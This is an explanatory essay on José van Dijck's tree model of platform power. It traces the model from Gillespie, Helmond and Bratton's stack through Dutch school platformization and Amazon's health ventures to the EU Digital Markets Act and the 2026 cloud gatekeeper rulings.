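# José van Dijck's platformization tree: the "Seeing the forest for the trees" model of platform power

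## From single platforms to a layered system, 2010 to 2020

José van Dijck is a Dutch media scholar at Utrecht University and a former president of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. In *Seeing the forest for the trees*, she pictures the digital economy as a tree. The roots are infrastructure, the trunk is services run mostly by five American companies, and the branches are sectors such as health and education. The journal *New Media & Society* published the article online on 8 July 2020 and in print in September 2021, so writers cite it under either year. A Portuguese translation, *Ver a Floresta por suas Árvores*, followed in 2022.

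Van Dijck begins by asking what makes the large American technology companies so powerful and their platforms so hard to govern. She answers that a small group of platforms, which both compete and coordinate, controls the core of the world's information systems, while regulators usually examine one issue at a time, such as market concentration or privacy. She intends the tree to show regulators the whole system. Over the previous ten years, researchers had argued about what a platform is and how much of the world around it they needed to study.

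### Four terms

*Platformisation* (Poell, Nieborg and van Dijck, 2019) gives the fullest definition of a *platform*, as a programmable digital infrastructure that shapes personalised interactions between end-users and "complementors", the outside firms and people who offer something through the platform. These interactions are organised by collecting and processing data. On Apple's App Store, for example, iPhone owners are the end-users and app developers are the complementors.

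*Platformization* is the process by which platforms' infrastructures, economic processes and rules penetrate economic sectors and spheres of life. A newspaper goes through it, for example, when its editors start consulting social media data before deciding what to run and where to post it.

A *platform ecosystem* is a set of networked platforms that depend on one another and share governing mechanisms. Van Dijck gave everyday examples in 2017. Airbnb built Google Maps into its pages and used Facebook and Google logins to check hosts and guests, Spotify ran on Google's cloud, and Netflix ran on Amazon's.

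*Public values* are what a democratic society wants its institutions to protect. Van Dijck (2021), in *Governing Trust in European Platform Societies*, lists privacy, security, tolerance, fairness, equality and autonomy. If a school makes its pupils sign in to their homework through a Google account, it puts at risk their privacy and its own freedom to choose its tools. Van Dijck grants that public values never prevailed over commercial ones in capitalist societies, but says that platformization adds new threats.

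### From a word to a process

Tarleton Gillespie, an American communication scholar, asked in 2010 why companies such as YouTube and Facebook had begun to call themselves platforms. In computing, the word meant a programmable base on which other people's software could run, such as an operating system. Social media companies kept the word but dropped the programmability. In the Social Media Collective's *The platform metaphor, revisited* (2017), Gillespie explained that the word let companies promise different things to different audiences. They could offer users an open field where anyone could take part, and advertisers a wide space in which to put products next to popular content. To regulators, they could present themselves as fair and impartial conduits that should not be held responsible for what their users did.

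Gillespie objected that the image of a platform suggests a flat surface, whereas these services rank and channel everything that passes through them. The image also hides how much human labour they need, including the work of moderators. He suggested that people examine the word and play with other metaphors rather than abolish it, and van Dijck soon took up this suggestion.

In 2015 the media scholar Anne Helmond coined the term "platformization" for a technical change in the web. Platforms were extending into other people's websites, and the owners of those sites were preparing their data for platforms to use. These connections were made through application programming interfaces (APIs), sets of commands that let one program request data or functions from another. For example, a news site that adds Facebook's Like button gives Facebook a presence on a page it does not own. This makes it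 hard to tell where Facebook ends, and a researcher who studies only facebook.com will miss much of what the company does.

Jean-Christophe Plantin and colleagues described two changes in an article that was already circulating in 2016 and reached print in 2018. Services that governments or regulated monopolies once provided were turning into platforms, which were often cheaper and more flexible but transferred what they called "wealth and responsibility to private enterprises". At the same time, the largest platforms were turning into infrastructures, and Plantin and colleagues compared their owners to the railway, telephone and electricity monopolies of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The second change matters more to the argument over regulation, because a society treats a railway differently from a popular website.

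Van Dijck drew on all three in *The platform as pizza* (2017), a short, deliberately silly essay that contains much of the later tree. She wrote that some platforms are "more equal than others", and she separated "infrastructural" services, many of them owned by the Big Five (Alphabet, the parent of Google; Amazon; Apple; Facebook, now Meta; and Microsoft), from the thousands of platforms that depend on them. She then asked for a proper taxonomy, which did not yet exist, because legislators could hardly assign duties to platform companies without first agreeing on what kind of company each one was. At the time, Uber was telling the European Court of Justice that it was not a taxi service, and Facebook was denying that it was a media company.

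In van Dijck's pizza metaphor, the Big Five make the crust in the United States and export it with a preference for proprietary data, commodification and personalisation built in. Cheese and tomato sauce are the connectors, and the toppings are sectoral services, which anyone may add. Van Dijck warned readers in advance that the metaphor would fail, and she explained where it did. It shows that the base differs from the toppings, but it shows little of the power the base has over them. It also misses how much people depend on platforms, since nobody has to eat pizza at every meal.

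The term "infrastructure" changes meaning between the pizza model and the tree model. In the 2017 pizza model, "infrastructural" services included search engines, app stores, payment systems and logins. In the tree article, most of these are in the trunk and are called intermediary platforms, while "infrastructure" refers to the cables, chips and data centres in the roots. The pizza model had no layer equivalent to the roots.

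*The Platform Society*, the 2018 book that van Dijck wrote with Thomas Poell and Martijn de Waal, extended platformization beyond Helmond's technical meaning. It connected the rebuilding of the web with economic, social and political change, and followed the process into sectors such as news, health care and education. The definition of a platform ecosystem given above comes from this book, as does the emphasis on shared mechanisms. One of these is datafication, which turns things that people did not previously count, such as whom they befriend or how far they walk, into data. The same mechanism acts on hospitals and newspapers once they work through platforms, even though they have little in common as institutions.

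A year later Poell and colleagues condensed this into the definition that van Dijck later used in the tree article. They defined platformization as the penetration of platforms' infrastructures, economic processes and "governmental frameworks" (their ways of setting and enforcing rules) into different sectors and spheres of life, together with the reorganisation of cultural practices and imaginations around platforms.

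App stores were their worked example. On the iPhone, Apple's store is the only route the company sanctions for installing other firms' software. This makes the store a market between developers and phone owners, and lets Apple decide which apps circulate and, indirectly, which data they gather. When developers adopt HealthKit, Apple's central repository for health and fitness data, they accept Apple's view of what counts as health data. Apple could set this standard in health, without running any clinics, only because so many developers chose to use HealthKit.

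In the tree article, van Dijck quotes only the first half of the 2019 definition. The second half covers what people do with platforms and how their habits change the platforms in return. Leaving it out fits the approach she announces in the article, which combines political economy with the social study of technology. As a result, the tree mainly shows institutions.

### The stack, and the case against it

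Before van Dijck proposed her tree, researchers' favourite picture of a layered digital world was the stack. Programmers use the term for software built in layers, each with its own job. A user's request travels down through the layers and the result comes back up. The design is modular, so engineers can replace one layer without changing the others, provided the new layer follows the same rules as the old one.

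The design theorist Benjamin Bratton stretched this idea to cover the planet. Bratton's *The Stack*, which came out in early 2016, has six layers:

- Earth supplies the minerals and energy.
- Cloud holds the data centres and the companies that run on them, Google among them.
- City is the built environment through which people and goods move.
- Address gives each person or object a name or number by which a system can find it.
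- Interface is what the eye and hand meet, such as a phone screen.
- User is whoever or whatever sends the request, which may be a person, a sensor or a piece of software.

Ordering a taxi by phone uses all six layers. The bottom layer is physical. In *Monoliths and Dimensions*, a review essay on the book, Carswell (2019) highlights its discussion of coltan, an ore used in phone components and mined largely in central Africa. Bratton calls the whole an "accidental megastructure" because nobody designed it as a single system.

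Marleen Stikker, a Dutch internet activist, used the word "stack" for a different purpose. Van Dijck cites Stikker's *Het internet is stuk* (2019) ("The internet is broken") for its distinction between a state stack, a company stack and a public stack. Waag, the Amsterdam institute that Stikker co-founded, had already drawn the three side by side for its *Public Stack Summit* (2018). Each stack includes every layer from natural resources and hardware, through protocols and applications, to business model and governance, but they differ in whom they serve. The company stack treats people as consumers and the state stack treats them as subjects, both with closed technology. The public stack treats people as citizens and uses open technology. Most of it does not exist yet, and Waag aims to find the gaps and help fill them.

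Van Dijck calls Bratton's work seminal but gives three reasons for dropping the image of the stack. First, some researchers treat individual platforms as separate from the wider digital and social infrastructures around them. Second, others assume that one can separate companies from the interests of states, which she thinks is getting harder to do. Third, a stack does not show that some platforms rank above others, which depend on them. She does not name anyone who makes the first two mistakes, so we would need to check whether Bratton or Stikker makes them.

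The first objection clearly does not apply to Bratton, whom van Dijck herself credits with seeing power grids, clouds and mobile apps as one computational apparatus instead of separate objects. In *The Black Stack*, an essay that preceded the book, Bratton (2014) starts from energy grids and mineral sourcing and objects to studying each kind of machine as if it were "spinning out" on its own. Waag's *How do we fix a broken internet?* also treats the layers as connected, comparing the stack to spekkoek, an Indonesian-Dutch layer cake in which one bad layer spoils the taste of the whole. The objection does fit a narrower, engineering use of the word "stack". In *Platform*, Helmond and van der Vlist link the stack metaphor with a technical view of the platform as an extensible body of code, with modules and interfaces. An analyst could accurately describe Facebook's code in that way without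 mentioning a power station or a newsroom.

The charge about states and companies is harder to settle. Bratton spends much of the 2014 essay on how the two are entangled. Cloud platforms provide maps, identity and other things people once got from states, while states may "evolve into Cloud platforms". He declines to predict which will absorb the other. But he and van Dijck disagree about Google's conflict with China from 2008 onwards. Bratton saw it as a conflict between a state bound to its territory and a company whose reach ran through the layers and ignored borders, not only as a quarrel between the proxies of two governments. Van Dijck reads the rivalry between the American and Chinese ecosystems as a clash between state powers that increasingly takes a corporate and technical form.

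Events since then have supported her reading, and Bratton has moved some way towards it. *Benjamin Bratton on Planetary Computation's Next Phase*, an essay adapted from the tenth-anniversary edition of his book, describes "Hemispherical Stacks", one each for China, the United States, India and the European Union. It also describes app bans, service withdrawals and closer direct ties between platforms and their host states. Bratton presents this as a development of his old theory, which is fair, since he always said that states would become more like clouds. But the borderless Google of 2014 has a much smaller part in the new account.

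Waag uses Stikker's three stacks, which separate state, company and public by name, mainly as a standard for design. Its *public stack design proces* defines a private stack by the interests that shape it, such as those of investors, and a public stack by whether it respects the user's rights as a citizen. The test for a public stack can also be applied to a mixed system. As a description of the present, the three-way division would have a real weakness, because public bodies increasingly rely on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for cloud services, and a government health app on Amazon's servers doesn't fit into any one stack.

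Van Dijck's case is strongest on rank, though it needs qualifying. Bratton does rank his layers. McKenzie Wark, reviewing his book for Public Seminar (2016), quotes his description of the Cloud as the "governing nexus", the layer that controls what information may pass up and down. Some stack theorists also rank platforms, and van Dijck cites work by Constantinides and colleagues (2018) that divides stacks into core and peripheral platforms. But a regulator could not readily tell from Bratton's six layers which companies cannot do without another company's service, or that Airbnb needs Google far more than Google needs Airbnb. Wark's summary of the Cloud chapter compares Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Google as different types of cloud, and puts Walmart, UPS and the Pentagon in the same layer.

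The stack's modularity makes the difficulty worse. Bratton says that whatever occupies a layer is "meant to be replaced by something new", with the whole left intact. This appeals to designers because the present arrangement could give way to a better one. But a competition authority has to determine whether anyone can replace Apple's app store in practice, and a model made of swappable parts seems to assume that someone can.

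The case against the stack succeeds against careless uses of the word and against the part of Bratton's account that concerns rank, but it does not refute him. Van Dijck still uses some of his vocabulary, calling the login, payment, search and app-store services in the trunk of her tree a stack.

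## The tree and how power moves through it

Fernando van der Vlist, a media scholar who also writes about platform metaphors, drew the tree for van Dijck's article. The drawing shows the American platform ecosystem as a giant sequoia. These are its layers, from the bottom up:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Roots | Precious metals; cables and satellites; internet exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another; protocols, the shared rules for addressing and sending data; data centres; devices and chips |
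| Trunk | Cloud services; web browsers; login and identification; data analytics; payment; search engines; email and messaging; app stores; social networks; online retail |
| Branches | Health, education, news, finance and mobility |

The roots have many kinds of owner. The internet's designers meant it to carry traffic without favouring any state or company, and van Dijck treats ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, as the ideal of governance by many parties. She sees this ideal under pressure from both companies and governments. Companies are taking over vital parts of the infrastructure. Google has spent billions of dollars on data centres and undersea cables, and in 2019 the investment firm Ethos Capital tried and failed to buy the .org domain for about $1 billion. Governments also want more control. The United States, for example, intervened against Huawei's part in building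 Europe's 5G networks.

The sectoral platforms in the branches also have a mix of owners, including the Big Five, older companies in the field, startups, governments and non-profit organisations. Companies lead a growing share of these services, even in health and education, where public bodies have traditionally been in charge.

Most of this variety disappears in the trunk, where the Big Five dominate and states and non-profits are almost absent. Their dominance matters because other organizations have to go through the trunk's intermediary platforms. Van Dijck calls these platforms obligatory passage points, a term from the French sociologist Michel Callon's 1986 study of scallop fishing. A company that wants to reach a mass audience goes through Facebook, and one that wants to sell in bulk goes through Amazon. A hospital that makes an app for its patients has to get it into Apple's and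 Google's app stores. The owner of such a platform can collect data from both sides, make money from it and decide who gets through.

### Rivals that need one another

The five companies also have to use each other's services. Van Dijck uses the business term "coopetition" for this mix of competition and cooperation. Facebook needs Apple and Google to carry its apps in their stores. According to her article, Apple's online storage service, iCloud, runs on Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, the cloud businesses of two competitors.

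The iCloud example was probably out of date before the article appeared. Reisinger (2018), in *Why Apple Relies on Google to Deliver This Service*, reported that Apple's security guide of January 2018 had replaced Azure with Google's cloud, though it was unclear whether Apple still used Azure. Apple's *iCloud security overview* (2021) gave Amazon and Google as examples of its hosts. A more recent version mentions third-party data centres without naming any.

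The general point still holds with the names changed, since Apple was still paying rivals to store its customers' files. But the example is weaker evidence of dependence than it seems. Apple could apparently switch suppliers, and it encrypts the files and controls the keys, so the host cannot read them. Amazon and Google therefore earn money without gaining access to the data, whereas van Dijck argues that power comes from controlling data flows. Facebook is a better example of dependence, because it could get onto the iPhone only through Apple's store.

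Dependence is also easier to show than coordination. Van Dijck's evidence for coordination is largely a 2019 remark by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that breaking up the companies would stop them from coordinating and working together. This is weak support for her claim that they jointly set the rules for online traffic. The more modest claim that each company has reasons not to cut the others off is better supported, and a regulator who examines them one at a time may miss this.

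### Vertical integration in Dutch schools

Van Dijck attributes the concentration of power in the trunk to three processes. The first is vertical integration, in which one company links its services and data flows across roots, trunk and branches. A company can extend its control down into hardware, as Apple did by reserving the iPhone's payment chip for Apple Pay, or up into a sector. Her example of the second is Google's classroom software, G Suite for Education (renamed Google Workspace for Education in 2021). It comes on Chromebooks, cheap laptops with Google's search engine, email and login built in, so a school that chooses the laptops has largely chosen Google's other services too.

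Kerssens and van Dijck (2021), in *The platformization of primary education in The Netherlands*, examined how this worked in practice. They reconstructed the Dutch market from websites, reports and company announcements, and surveyed ICT coordinators across the country about the products their schools used. The survey did not record how many pupils used each product or how heavily, so they drew no quantitative conclusions from it. Their market figures come from Dutch newspapers, which put Google's share of primary education at an estimated 70 per cent in 2020 and reported that primary and secondary schools bought 170,000 Chromebooks in 2018.

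In the lesson they describe, a pupil opens a Chromebook and uses a Google account to sign in to Prowise Go, a Dutch product that puts a school's learning materials behind a single login. Prowise Go is in the education branch, but the Google service that confirms the pupil's identity is in the trunk. The pupil then does a spelling exercise in Prowise Learn, which adapts to the answers. The results go into the school's own tracking system, automatically or by hand, depending on the data standard the software follows. The teacher then hands out a grammar assignment through Google Classroom, and the pupil writes it in Google Docs, which stores it in Google's cloud. By the end of the lesson, the school and Prowise hold part of the record, and Google holds the account and the written work.

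Kerssens and van Dijck warn that linked accounts could connect a pupil's activity at school with services outside it, and that even anonymised data from many pupils could help Google improve its software and strengthen its hold on the sector. They did not trace the data themselves, so these are arguments about what the system makes possible. Their strongest evidence is a 2021 assessment by Dutch educational associations, which found that Google's handling of data in the school package broke European privacy law and carried significant risks.

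The study's most useful addition to the tree is a distinction between two ways of connecting software. Under *interoperability*, services with different owners exchange data according to rules they have agreed on. Under *intraoperability*, one owner connects its own services and channels the data into them. Either can give a teacher a single login, but intraoperability puts one owner in charge of the connections instead of several.

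Dutch schools had put years of work into the first approach. In 2013 publishers, suppliers and schools launched Basispoort, a shared login open to any provider that accepts its terms. The sector later added a common format for exchanging test results, a privacy agreement and an encrypted pupil identifier called ECK-iD, which lets pupils use different products without revealing their identity. None of the big American companies joined Basispoort.

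Google stayed outside the Dutch agreements but still reached schools, partly through Dutch firms. One of these, Prowise, signed the agreements and also became an official Google partner in 2017. Kerssens and van Dijck found that the two companies needed each other. Prowise could offer the Dutch publishers' materials, which Google could not offer without signing, and Google could offer cloud storage, device management and login. Google therefore benefited from the open Dutch system without opening its own. No one forced the schools to accept this, but they had little time, money or technical expertise to spare and found a complete package hard to refuse.

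Basispoort also complicates the claim that public bodies are almost absent from the trunk, because login is a trunk service and schools had a share in running this one. But it served only one sector in one country, and it could not make Google take part. Kerssens and van Es (2025), in *Fostering Autonomy in the Digital Classroom*, still see collective action by schools, public organisations and suppliers as the way for schools to strengthen their control over data and teaching.

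### Facebook and the thickening trunk

Plantin and colleagues had described infrastructuralization, in which large platforms turn into infrastructure. In van Dijck's tree, this thickens the trunk as a company adds more services at the same level. Her example is Facebook, which had more than two billion users and which Zuckerberg often called social infrastructure. She attributes its strength mainly to something users cannot see, the company's ability to connect data from Facebook, WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger with data from its login, advertising and analytics services.

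An online shop might advertise on Instagram, let customers sign in with Facebook and measure its sales with Facebook's tools. Leaving Meta would be far harder for this shop than for one that only bought adverts, because it would have to replace all three services at once and might lose touch with customers who had no other login.

The evidence in the article does not fully support this claim. A large number of users shows that a service is popular, and Zuckerberg had an obvious interest in presenting his company as a public necessity. Van Dijck accepts that no single intermediary platform is essential for everything people do online. Whether Facebook counts as infrastructure seems to depend on who is using it. The shop may be unable to leave, while two friends who chat on Messenger can quickly agree to switch apps. The article gives no threshold at which a popular service becomes infrastructure.

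### Amazon goes into health care

In cross-sectorization, a company expands from one branch into others and can combine the data it gathers in each. Van Dijck illustrates this with three health ventures that Amazon began or bought in 2018. Amazon Comprehend Medical is software for searching medical records. PillPack was an online pharmacy. Haven, which van Dijck describes as an insurance business for 1.2 million employees, was a joint venture with two other companies. She suggests that Amazon could become a single place where people get a diagnosis, order their medicine and have it delivered, while the company learns more about them by combining the data.

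Haven failed first. *Bid to address health costs by 3 corporate giants is over* (Murphy, 2021) reported on 4 January that Amazon, the investment company Berkshire Hathaway and the bank JPMorgan Chase were dissolving it. It had closed by the time van Dijck's article came out in print that September. The partners' closing statement, reproduced in Healthcare Innovation's *Haven Healthcare Joint Venture Disbanded by Amazon, Berkshire Hathaway, JPMorgan Chase*, listed pilot projects in primary care, insurance and drug prices, and promised only informal collaboration. S&P Global's *Amazon is likely to boost its own healthcare ambitions* (2021) gave competing priorities, unclear goals and leadership problems as possible causes of the failure.

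PillPack, which Amazon had bought for $753 million, did better. Bloomberg (2020) reported that Amazon launched Amazon Pharmacy in November 2020 as a section of its regular shopping site and app, with discounts for Prime subscribers. Amazon ran PillPack separately for some years, then added PillPack's main service, which sorts medicines into packets by date and time, to Amazon Pharmacy.

Another failure came in between, when Amazon closed Amazon Care, an online medical service that it admitted was "not a complete enough offering" (Hearing, 2022, *Amazon mothballing virtual health care service*).

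By autumn 2026 Amazon had nonetheless built something close to what van Dijck had imagined. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Fills the Prescription ChatGPT Can’t* (2026), a Prime member can ask Amazon about a symptom, get an answer from a clinician and have a prescription delivered, all in the app they use for shopping. It is unclear how much of the market this will win. Amazon plans same-day delivery of medicines to about 4,500 American cities and towns by the end of 2026, but EMARKETER judges in *Amazon Pharmacy grows same-day Rx network, but scale remains elusive* that the pharmacy has yet to become a large business.

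Van Dijck was right about the direction Amazon would take, although the company could not save two of the ventures along the way, Haven and Amazon Care. Its pharmacy seems to have gained from its place beside a shop that people already used, as her model would predict. But the history supports only half of her definition. A shared app shows that Amazon has joined the services together, but not that it combines prescriptions with shopping records, and she expects the extra power to come from combining data.

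There is wider, though not very precise, evidence that the same companies turn up in many sectors. In *Verantwoording Praatplaat Digitale afhankelijkheid in beeld* (2025), the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch technology assessment institute, found Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta prominent in education, science, health care, government and news media. It gathered press reports, interviews and research to start a discussion, not to provide a complete survey, and noted that recent figures on public bodies' use of these companies are scarce. It sorted the services by the layers of a stack rather than by van Dijck's tree.

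### Where the drawing gets into difficulty

The drawing and the article place cloud services differently. In the drawing, they are at the bottom of the trunk. In the text, van Dijck first puts them in a border zone between roots and trunk, then counts Amazon Web Services as part of Amazon's trunk, and later gives cloud services as an example of infrastructure. The placement affects her argument because Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the cloud. If cloud services belong in the roots, the roots are less diverse than she describes.

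She answers that the border is indeed blurred, because the companies build infrastructure into their services. She wants the law to settle which category the cloud belongs to, since each would carry different duties. That is a reasonable answer for the cloud, but she doesn't explain why other services change position. The drawing puts browsers in the trunk, while the text puts them on the devices. Operating systems such as iOS and Android appear only in the text, although they largely determine which app stores a phone can use.

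The drawing also marks services as either private or public and non-profit, but the article gives no method for classifying them. A reader cannot tell whether the marking reflects the number of providers, their share of users or who owns them, and these measures can give opposite results. For instance, anyone may use the internet's basic protocols, but companies own much of the equipment that runs them. Basispoort, which publishers and schools set up together, would be hard to classify at all. The marking is best read as van Dijck's judgement.

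A deeper objection is that the tree metaphor makes the development of platforms look like natural growth. Van Dijck compares data to the oxygen and carbon dioxide that a tree exchanges with the air, and data processing to photosynthesis. She also writes of invisible forces shaping the tree. But people at Google decide what a Chromebook records, while a leaf makes no such decision. *Your platform is not an ecosystem* (2022), a Crooked Timber essay, complains that the related term "ecosystem" usually refers to software, services and hardware with a single corporate owner, and that people use it so often that "we've stopped noticing". Maroš Krivý, a professor of urban studies, traced the history of the ecosystem metaphor. According to the Estonian Academy of Arts' *New article by Maroš Krivý*, he found that it encourages people to adapt to digital capitalism and plays down the possibility of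 challenging it.

This objection only partly applies to van Dijck. She calls the tree only a metaphor, declines to develop the biology, and says that human as well as non-human actors drive platformization. She also sketches a different, European tree, which would make no sense if she thought the present shape were natural. In her account of the three processes, companies buy, bundle and exclude, which are clearly deliberate acts. The objection therefore counts mainly against the passages about air and nutrients. It also shows that the model has no process for retreat. Her sequoia only gets taller and thicker, but Amazon closed two health ventures within two years.

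Helmond and van der Vlist raise a different concern, which carries some weight because van der Vlist drew the tree. They find the tree helpful for showing how sectors depend on the layers below. But they warn that general discussions of platformization, by emphasizing giants such as Google and Meta, "may inadvertently overshadow the central roles" of app developers and business partners, especially early on. They ask researchers to find out who took part in each case and why they joined or resisted.

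The 2020 article says little about such people, who would all be somewhere in the foliage, but the Dutch school study covers much of what it leaves out. Google's progress in Dutch schools depended on Prowise and similar firms, which had their own reasons for working with Google and could offer schools something Google could not. A regulator who looked only at the trunk would see Google's login and cloud, and might overlook the Dutch supplier whose contract brought them into the classroom.

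## What the article asked of Europe, and the rules that followed

Van Dijck argues that the trunk is hard to regulate because the law has no settled category for it. Utility regulators oversee infrastructure, and banking, media and education authorities oversee their own sectors. A search engine or login service serves all of these fields without belonging to any one of them. General laws on competition, privacy and fundamental rights apply, but each protects one kind of interest, such as the consumer's or the citizen's. Van Dijck adds that technology companies deliberately keep shifting their services between the categories.

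### Amazon, Facebook and one law at a time

Her example from competition law is the work of Lina Khan, an American lawyer who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission. Khan argued that Amazon can use its cloud business to learn how smaller companies are doing, for example by seeing how fast a start-up that rents its servers is growing. Amazon can combine this with data from its marketplace and delivery service to favour its own products and obstruct a smaller rival. Khan proposed a preventive ban on this kind of vertical integration. She also suggested treating some crucial platforms as common carriers, which, like railways, must serve all customers on equal terms. That would require a new legal definition of an essential service.

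On media law, van Dijck draws on a 2019 book by the American media scholar Philip Napoli, who argued that Facebook presents itself as both a public square and a market, and so avoids answering to the public as either. Facebook writes its own rules on hate speech and false news without a newspaper's liability. American law allows this because Section 230, a provision from 1996, protects online services from liability for what other people post, even when the service selects and filters the posts. Napoli concluded that people's reasons for wanting to regulate social media no longer match the legal grounds for doing so.

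Van Dijck takes both cases as proof that narrow laws stop governments from protecting wider interests, but Napoli's case supports this better than Khan's. Khan's ban would cut the links between cloud, marketplace and delivery, which are the kind of links the tree is supposed to reveal. Competition law can evidently deal with connections between layers, but it is much less useful when those connections harm something other than competition, such as a patient's privacy.

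Europe had more laws to work with, but it also used them one at a time. *Reframing platform power* (van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell, 2019) begins with the €1.5 billion fine that the European Commission imposed on Google's parent company in March 2019 over online advertising. The EU's data protection law had taken effect the year before, and Germany was pressing platforms to remove illegal content. In the tree article, van Dijck calls these efforts a patchwork that had produced no systemic change. She wanted Europe to start from principles instead. Europe lacked large technology companies of its own, but it controlled access to a huge market and had a long tradition of balancing companies, governments and civil society.

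### Three sets of principles

Van Dijck's legal principles would define each layer and what its owners owe the public. Owners of cloud services might have to be neutral and open to all if the law classed those services as infrastructure, but might be liable for content if it classed them as intermediary platforms. A social network classed as a sectoral service, as a news organisation is, would have different duties. She leaves open whether intermediary platforms should have their own legal status or have to choose between the rules for infrastructure and those for sectors.

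Van Dijck's technical principles concern the design of data systems and apply to all three layers. The main ones are interoperability and data portability, which lets people take their data with them when they change services. She argues that making both compulsory by law would support rules against vertical integration and cross-sectorization.

She also invokes the FAIR principles, a set of guidelines for managing scientific data. The Portuguese translation of her article wrongly expands the acronym as fairness, accountability, interoperability and responsibility. FAIR stands for findability, accessibility, interoperability and reusability, as Jacobsen, de Miranda Azevedo and colleagues (2020) explain in *FAIR principles*. The mistake matters because a company could make its data easy to find and reuse while treating the people the data describe unfairly.

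FAIR's 15 guiding principles leave the choice of technology open by design. Jacobsen and colleagues think this probably helped the principles spread, but it also led people to interpret them inconsistently, which risks producing incompatible systems. Van Dijck's plan could run into the same problem if regulators only told companies to be "interoperable" without specifying how.

Van Dijck's democratic principles concern who decides questions such as whether a company may connect data from schools and hospitals with data from outside the public sector. Under what she calls data sovereignty, users would control how services store and process their data. They could keep the data private, donate them anonymously to a common pool or share them with platforms they choose. Her model for this is Solid, a project by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, in which people keep their data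 in their own store and give apps access to it.

Van Dijck says that a full account of the principles is beyond the scope of her article. She does not say who would enforce them or what should happen when they conflict. A cloud company, for example, can hardly be neutral towards its customers and also answer for everything they store, so deciding which category it belongs to would settle a political dispute.

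### The European tree and GAIA-X

Van der Vlist's second drawing shows a European tree that might result from these principles. It has the same layers and ten trunk services as the American tree, but it is federated and decentralised, with switching points between and within all the layers. At each point, users could change platforms and decide what happens to their data. For example, a patient might log in to a hospital's app through one provider, keep their records with another, and later replace either provider without losing the other.

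The drawing does not show who would build the switching points or pay for them. Competitors can set one up, as they did with Basispoort, the Dutch schools' shared login. But Google reached classrooms without joining Basispoort, so an open system may need a way to make the largest companies take part.

Van Dijck's most concrete hope was GAIA-X, a Franco-German plan for a European data infrastructure based on data sovereignty, interoperability and decentralisation. Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, had called for a European public cloud in 2019. GAIA-X became a Brussels-based association that writes standards and awards labels to cloud services but doesn't run a cloud. It admitted Amazon, Google and Microsoft as members. Scaleway, a French cloud company and founding member, left in 2021, complaining that the project was reinforcing the status quo. GAIA-X may help customers compare and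 combine services, but it has not produced the alternative trunk that van Dijck hoped for.

### The Digital Markets Act and the trunk

The Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in December 2020, five months after van Dijck's article appeared online. It entered into force on 1 November 2022, according to European Sources Online. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies with lasting control over an important gateway between businesses and their customers. The gatekeeper concept is close to van Dijck's obligatory passage point. The European Parliament's *Digital Markets Act*, a summary of the law, describes a gatekeeper as "a private rule-maker in digital markets".

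The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) lists ten kinds of "core platform service". They overlap heavily with the services in van Dijck's trunk:

| Service in the trunk | Treatment in the DMA |
|---|---|
| Cloud services | Core platform service |
| Web browsers | Core platform service |
| Login and identification | Not on the list, but gatekeepers may not force other businesses to use theirs |
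| Data analytics | Not on the list, but advertisers and publishers get access to gatekeepers' measuring tools |
| Payment | Not on the list, but the same ban applies as for login |
| Search engines | Core platform service |
| Email and messaging | Core platform service |
| App stores | Core platform service, as an intermediary between developers and users |
| Social networks | Core platform service |
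| Online retail | Core platform service where other businesses sell through the site |

The list also includes operating systems, virtual assistants, video sharing and advertising. It includes nothing from the branches. The DMA expressly excludes markets for communications networks, such as cables, which are in the roots.

Being on the list creates no duties until the Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper and names the services that count. It presumes that a company qualifies if it is large enough and one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. It can also designate a company that misses these numbers. One factor it may then consider is "vertical integration", including a company's ability to combine data from different sources, which is the part of the law that most resembles van Dijck's argument.

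The most important duty for van Dijck's purposes is that a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from a designated service with data from any of its other services without the user's consent. If Amazon opened a pharmacy in Europe, it would need a customer's consent to add their prescriptions to their marketplace record, and could not rely on its business interests instead.

In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under this rule. Meta had made users of Facebook and Instagram choose between letting it combine their data for advertising and paying for a subscription, and the Commission ruled that this was not a proper choice. On the same day the Commission fined Apple €500 million for preventing app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers outside its store.

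The interoperability duties are more uneven. If a competitor asks, a designated messaging service must let the competitor's users exchange texts, pictures and files with its own users. The duty extends to group chats two years after designation, and to voice and video calls after four. The service must keep the same level of encryption and share only the personal data needed for the connection. Social networks have no such duty, so Facebook does not have to let people on another network read or answer posts.

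Gatekeepers must also give users continuous, real-time access to their data, free of charge, so that they can take it elsewhere. Van Dijck asked for more than this portability, which gives users a copy while the company keeps its own. Under Solid, users would decide where their data is stored.

### Apple opens its payment chip

As long as Apple reserved the iPhone's payment chip for Apple Pay, a bank's customers could not use the bank's own app to pay by holding the phone to a shop's card reader.

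The Commission opened a case in June 2020 under ordinary competition law. In July 2024 it made Apple's promises legally binding. For ten years, Apple must let other payment apps in the European Economic Area use the chip for free. Vipps, a Norwegian payment app, began offering payments this way that December.

This partly contradicts van Dijck's claim that cases against single companies do not change the system. An old law, applied to one company, broke a link between roots and trunk, although it took four years to open one chip. The DMA now applies the principle more generally by requiring gatekeepers with a designated operating system to give other companies the same access to a device's features as their own services have. Gatekeepers may restrict this access only as far as is strictly necessary to protect the device or its software. No one has to prove for each feature that closing it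 harms competition.

### The unfinished decision on the cloud

The Digital Markets Act covers cloud services, but for years none of them had a gatekeeper's duties. The act's user thresholds suit services that people use directly, whereas someone watching Netflix relies on Amazon's servers without being a customer of Amazon's cloud.

On 18 November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. On 25 June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that they should. The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reported that they were the largest and second-largest cloud providers in the EU, although neither met the numerical thresholds. The Commission's reasons, summarised in TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人，亚马逊、微软面临更严格审查*, include the high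 cost of switching and the companies' artificial intelligence tools, which had become decisive when businesses chose a cloud provider. Much of the growth in demand for AI was staying within the two companies' own ecosystems.

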